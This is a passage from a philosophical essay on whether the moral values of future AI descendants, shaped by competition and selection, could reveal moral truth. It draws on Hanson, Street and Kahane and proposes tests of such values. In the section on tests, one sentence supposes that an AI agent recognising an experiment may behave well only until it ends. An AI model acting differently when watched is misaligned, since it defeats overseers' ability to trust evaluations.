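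These explanations fit some cases badly. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 and then spent decades trying to stop other countries' slave ships. In 1999 Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year for about sixty years. The historian Eric Williams had argued in 1944 that abolition suited British economic interests, but many later historians disagree. A change that goes against a society's interests is better evidence that arguments persuaded people than one that makes it richer. But the arguments may have worked by appealing to values people already had, such as Christian ones, so they needn't have revealed an independent truth.

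Convergence could also support narrower moral circles. Suppose that over a thousand years, every lineage of AI descendants gradually stopped caring about outsiders. By Huemer's reasoning, that trend would need explaining too, and one possible explanation would be that outsiders don't matter. His defenders could reply that competition explains the narrowing, but then they would have to look just as hard for pressures that explain the liberal trend.

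### Present people's own circles

People today can't condemn AI descendants merely for getting their values from selection, because human values came from selection and upbringing too. If coming from selection were enough reason to dismiss a narrow moral circle, it would also be enough reason to dismiss a mother's love for her baby.

For Street this isn't a problem, since she thinks people can only judge values by other values they hold. Someone who cares about pigs can object to descendants who don't, even if her concern has no better origin than their indifference. A realist is in a harder position, because she wants to say that the descendants are mistaken and needs some reason to think that she isn't.

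The cause of the change does help people decide whether to defer to AI descendants. Crisp thinks philosophers who disagree with equally capable colleagues should suspend judgement. AI descendants might be far more capable than any philosopher, so if they thought pigs didn't matter, people would seem to have strong reason to doubt themselves. They would have less reason if competition would have led the descendants to that opinion regardless of the arguments. But the descendants could raise the same doubt about human opinions.

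### Hanson's prediction

Hanson (2021) argues in *On Evolved Values* that people now pursue a jumble of desires that happened to help their ancestors reproduce. In a new environment those desires can stop helping, as when contraception separated sex from having children. He therefore expects that, after enough further evolution, our descendants will know simply and directly that they value having more descendants, and will work out everything else from that. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

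The prediction applies to both artificial and biological descendants, in almost any kind of society. If mobs punish anyone who breaks their norms, descendants will learn to please them. If a world government decides who may reproduce, descendants will try to gain influence over it. Such agents might cooperate with everyone but care only about their own lineage.

Hanson's case is stronger as a prediction about behaviour than about values. Christiano's patient planner, who means to help others once the competition is over, also tries to grow as fast as possible for now. Hanson says only that evolved values should affect behaviour in roughly the same way as wanting many descendants. He expects a direct desire for descendants to win because it is simpler, but a planner with one other distant goal is hardly more complicated. He also allows that some stable outcomes might serve other values, though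 he thinks they would be hard to maintain.

The only way Hanson sees to avoid this is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. That would require a strong government over the whole civilisation, and it would work only until the civilisation met expanding aliens. He also fears that such a society would slowly rot, and he doesn't think the result is worth it.

### From prediction to recommendation

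David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how. Hanson forecasts that agents who value only reproduction will inherit the future. He may be right, but it doesn't follow that they should.

His opinion that stopping evolution would require too great a sacrifice is a different kind of claim, because it depends on how bad it would be if nobody in the future cared about anyone else for their own sake. Someone who thought this would be a catastrophe might prefer even a slowly decaying government to letting evolution continue.

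Predictions about selection still matter to people with other values, because selection affects what they can achieve. Hanson's example is someone who builds a useful bridge in a way that reduces her influence on later generations, leaving fewer people like her to build the next one. Suppose one family builds ten bridges and then dies out, while another builds one bridge in each of thirty generations. Anyone who cares about bridges should prefer the second family. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson complains that people who claim to care about the distant future argue about what they want and ignore the competition that limits what they can get. This is fair, but it is advice about means and leaves people free to choose their goals.

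### What descendants' approval would show

The descendants' contentment with their own values is not a good answer to objections from people today, because they would be content in either future. Descendants with a wide moral circle would look back on factory farming with horror, while those with a narrow one might regard concern for pigs as people now regard the fear of witches. An agent that could edit itself would probably have changed any values it disliked.

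Evidence favours one claim over another only if we would be more likely to see it when the first claim is true. Suppose 99 per cent of descendants with narrow moral circles would approve of their circle whether or not it was the right one. Their approval would then be no evidence that it is right. Derek Parfit argued, in a passage Kahane quotes, that if evolution would have given us all an attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that we all have it is no reason to think it is justified. Kahane also imagines cult members who discover that they admire their leader only because someone brainwashed them. They should conclude that they have no reason to think him great.

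Large numbers don't help unless the judges are independent. If five judges each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, reach their views separately and all agree, the odds that they are right rise from even to about 7.6 to 1. A trillion copies of one mind that all agree count as a single judge, and the odds rise only to 1.5 to 1.

A population's disapproval of its own narrowed moral circle would tell us more than its approval. If competition had narrowed the circle and members came to believe they were wronging outsiders, even though that belief slowed their growth, selection would be a poor explanation for the belief. It would be worth finding out what had persuaded them.

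The descendants' approval of their values matters somewhat, since agents at peace with their values are probably happier than agents who regret them. On Street's view, the descendants' values would also determine what they had reason to do. But people choosing between the two futures today have to rely on their own values.

### Three tests

Telling people what caused one of their values, and seeing whether they keep it, is a better test than asking whether they like it. A man who distrusts left-handed people will probably stop if he learns that his grandmother invented the idea to spite a neighbour. Parents still love their children after reading about kin selection. To try this on AI descendants, people could show them an accurate history of their lineage, including what happened to the copies that disagreed. The test is good at catching values that depend on a false belief, but deep values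 pass it far too easily, and it may not distinguish a fanatic's values from a saint's.

Another test is whether reasons as well as pressure led to the value. The two can work together. As Kahane says, a skin disease might have driven Marx to look for arguments that turned out to be good, which is different from inventing excuses for what he already believed. Researchers could reward one group of AI systems for helping outsiders and another for ignoring them, then give both groups the same evidence and arguments. The arguments would be partly shaping the groups' values if both moved towards the same view, but not if each produced a fluent defence of whatever it had been rewarded for.

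This test bears most directly on whether a value is right, but passing it doesn't prove that the value is right. Both groups might have learned the same mistake from the same human books, and Street would add that their reasoning has to start from values they didn't reach by reasoning.

The remaining test is whether the value would last if conditions changed. Customers might stop rewarding kindness, or danger might return and narrow people's concern, as Buchanan and Powell expect. Researchers can withdraw the reward and see whether the value lasts, though an agent that recognises the experiment may behave well until it ends. The test matters most for those who can't reward kindness, such as a pig or a person with nothing left to sell. A value that lasts isn't necessarily right, since hostility to outsiders could last for ever in a world at war.

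The tests can disagree about the same value:

| Value | Survives learning its cause | Reasons led to it | Lasts if conditions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent's love | Almost always | Rarely | Usually, though hardship can weaken it |
| Wide concern that customers reward | Perhaps, if it is sincere | Only if arguments also persuaded the agents | Doubtful once the rewards stop |
| Wide concern that arguments produced | Probably | Yes | Until it slows growth too much |
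| Narrow concern that competition produced | Probably | Unlikely | Until caring about outsiders brings an advantage |

Most parents never needed an argument to love their children, and hardly anyone thinks less of their love for that. They could still give a good argument if asked, because children need someone who loves them. AI descendants could be in a similar position if they had wide moral concern because customers favored it. The fact that they had this concern would not be evidence that it was right, but pigs' interest in not suffering would still be just as good a reason for it.
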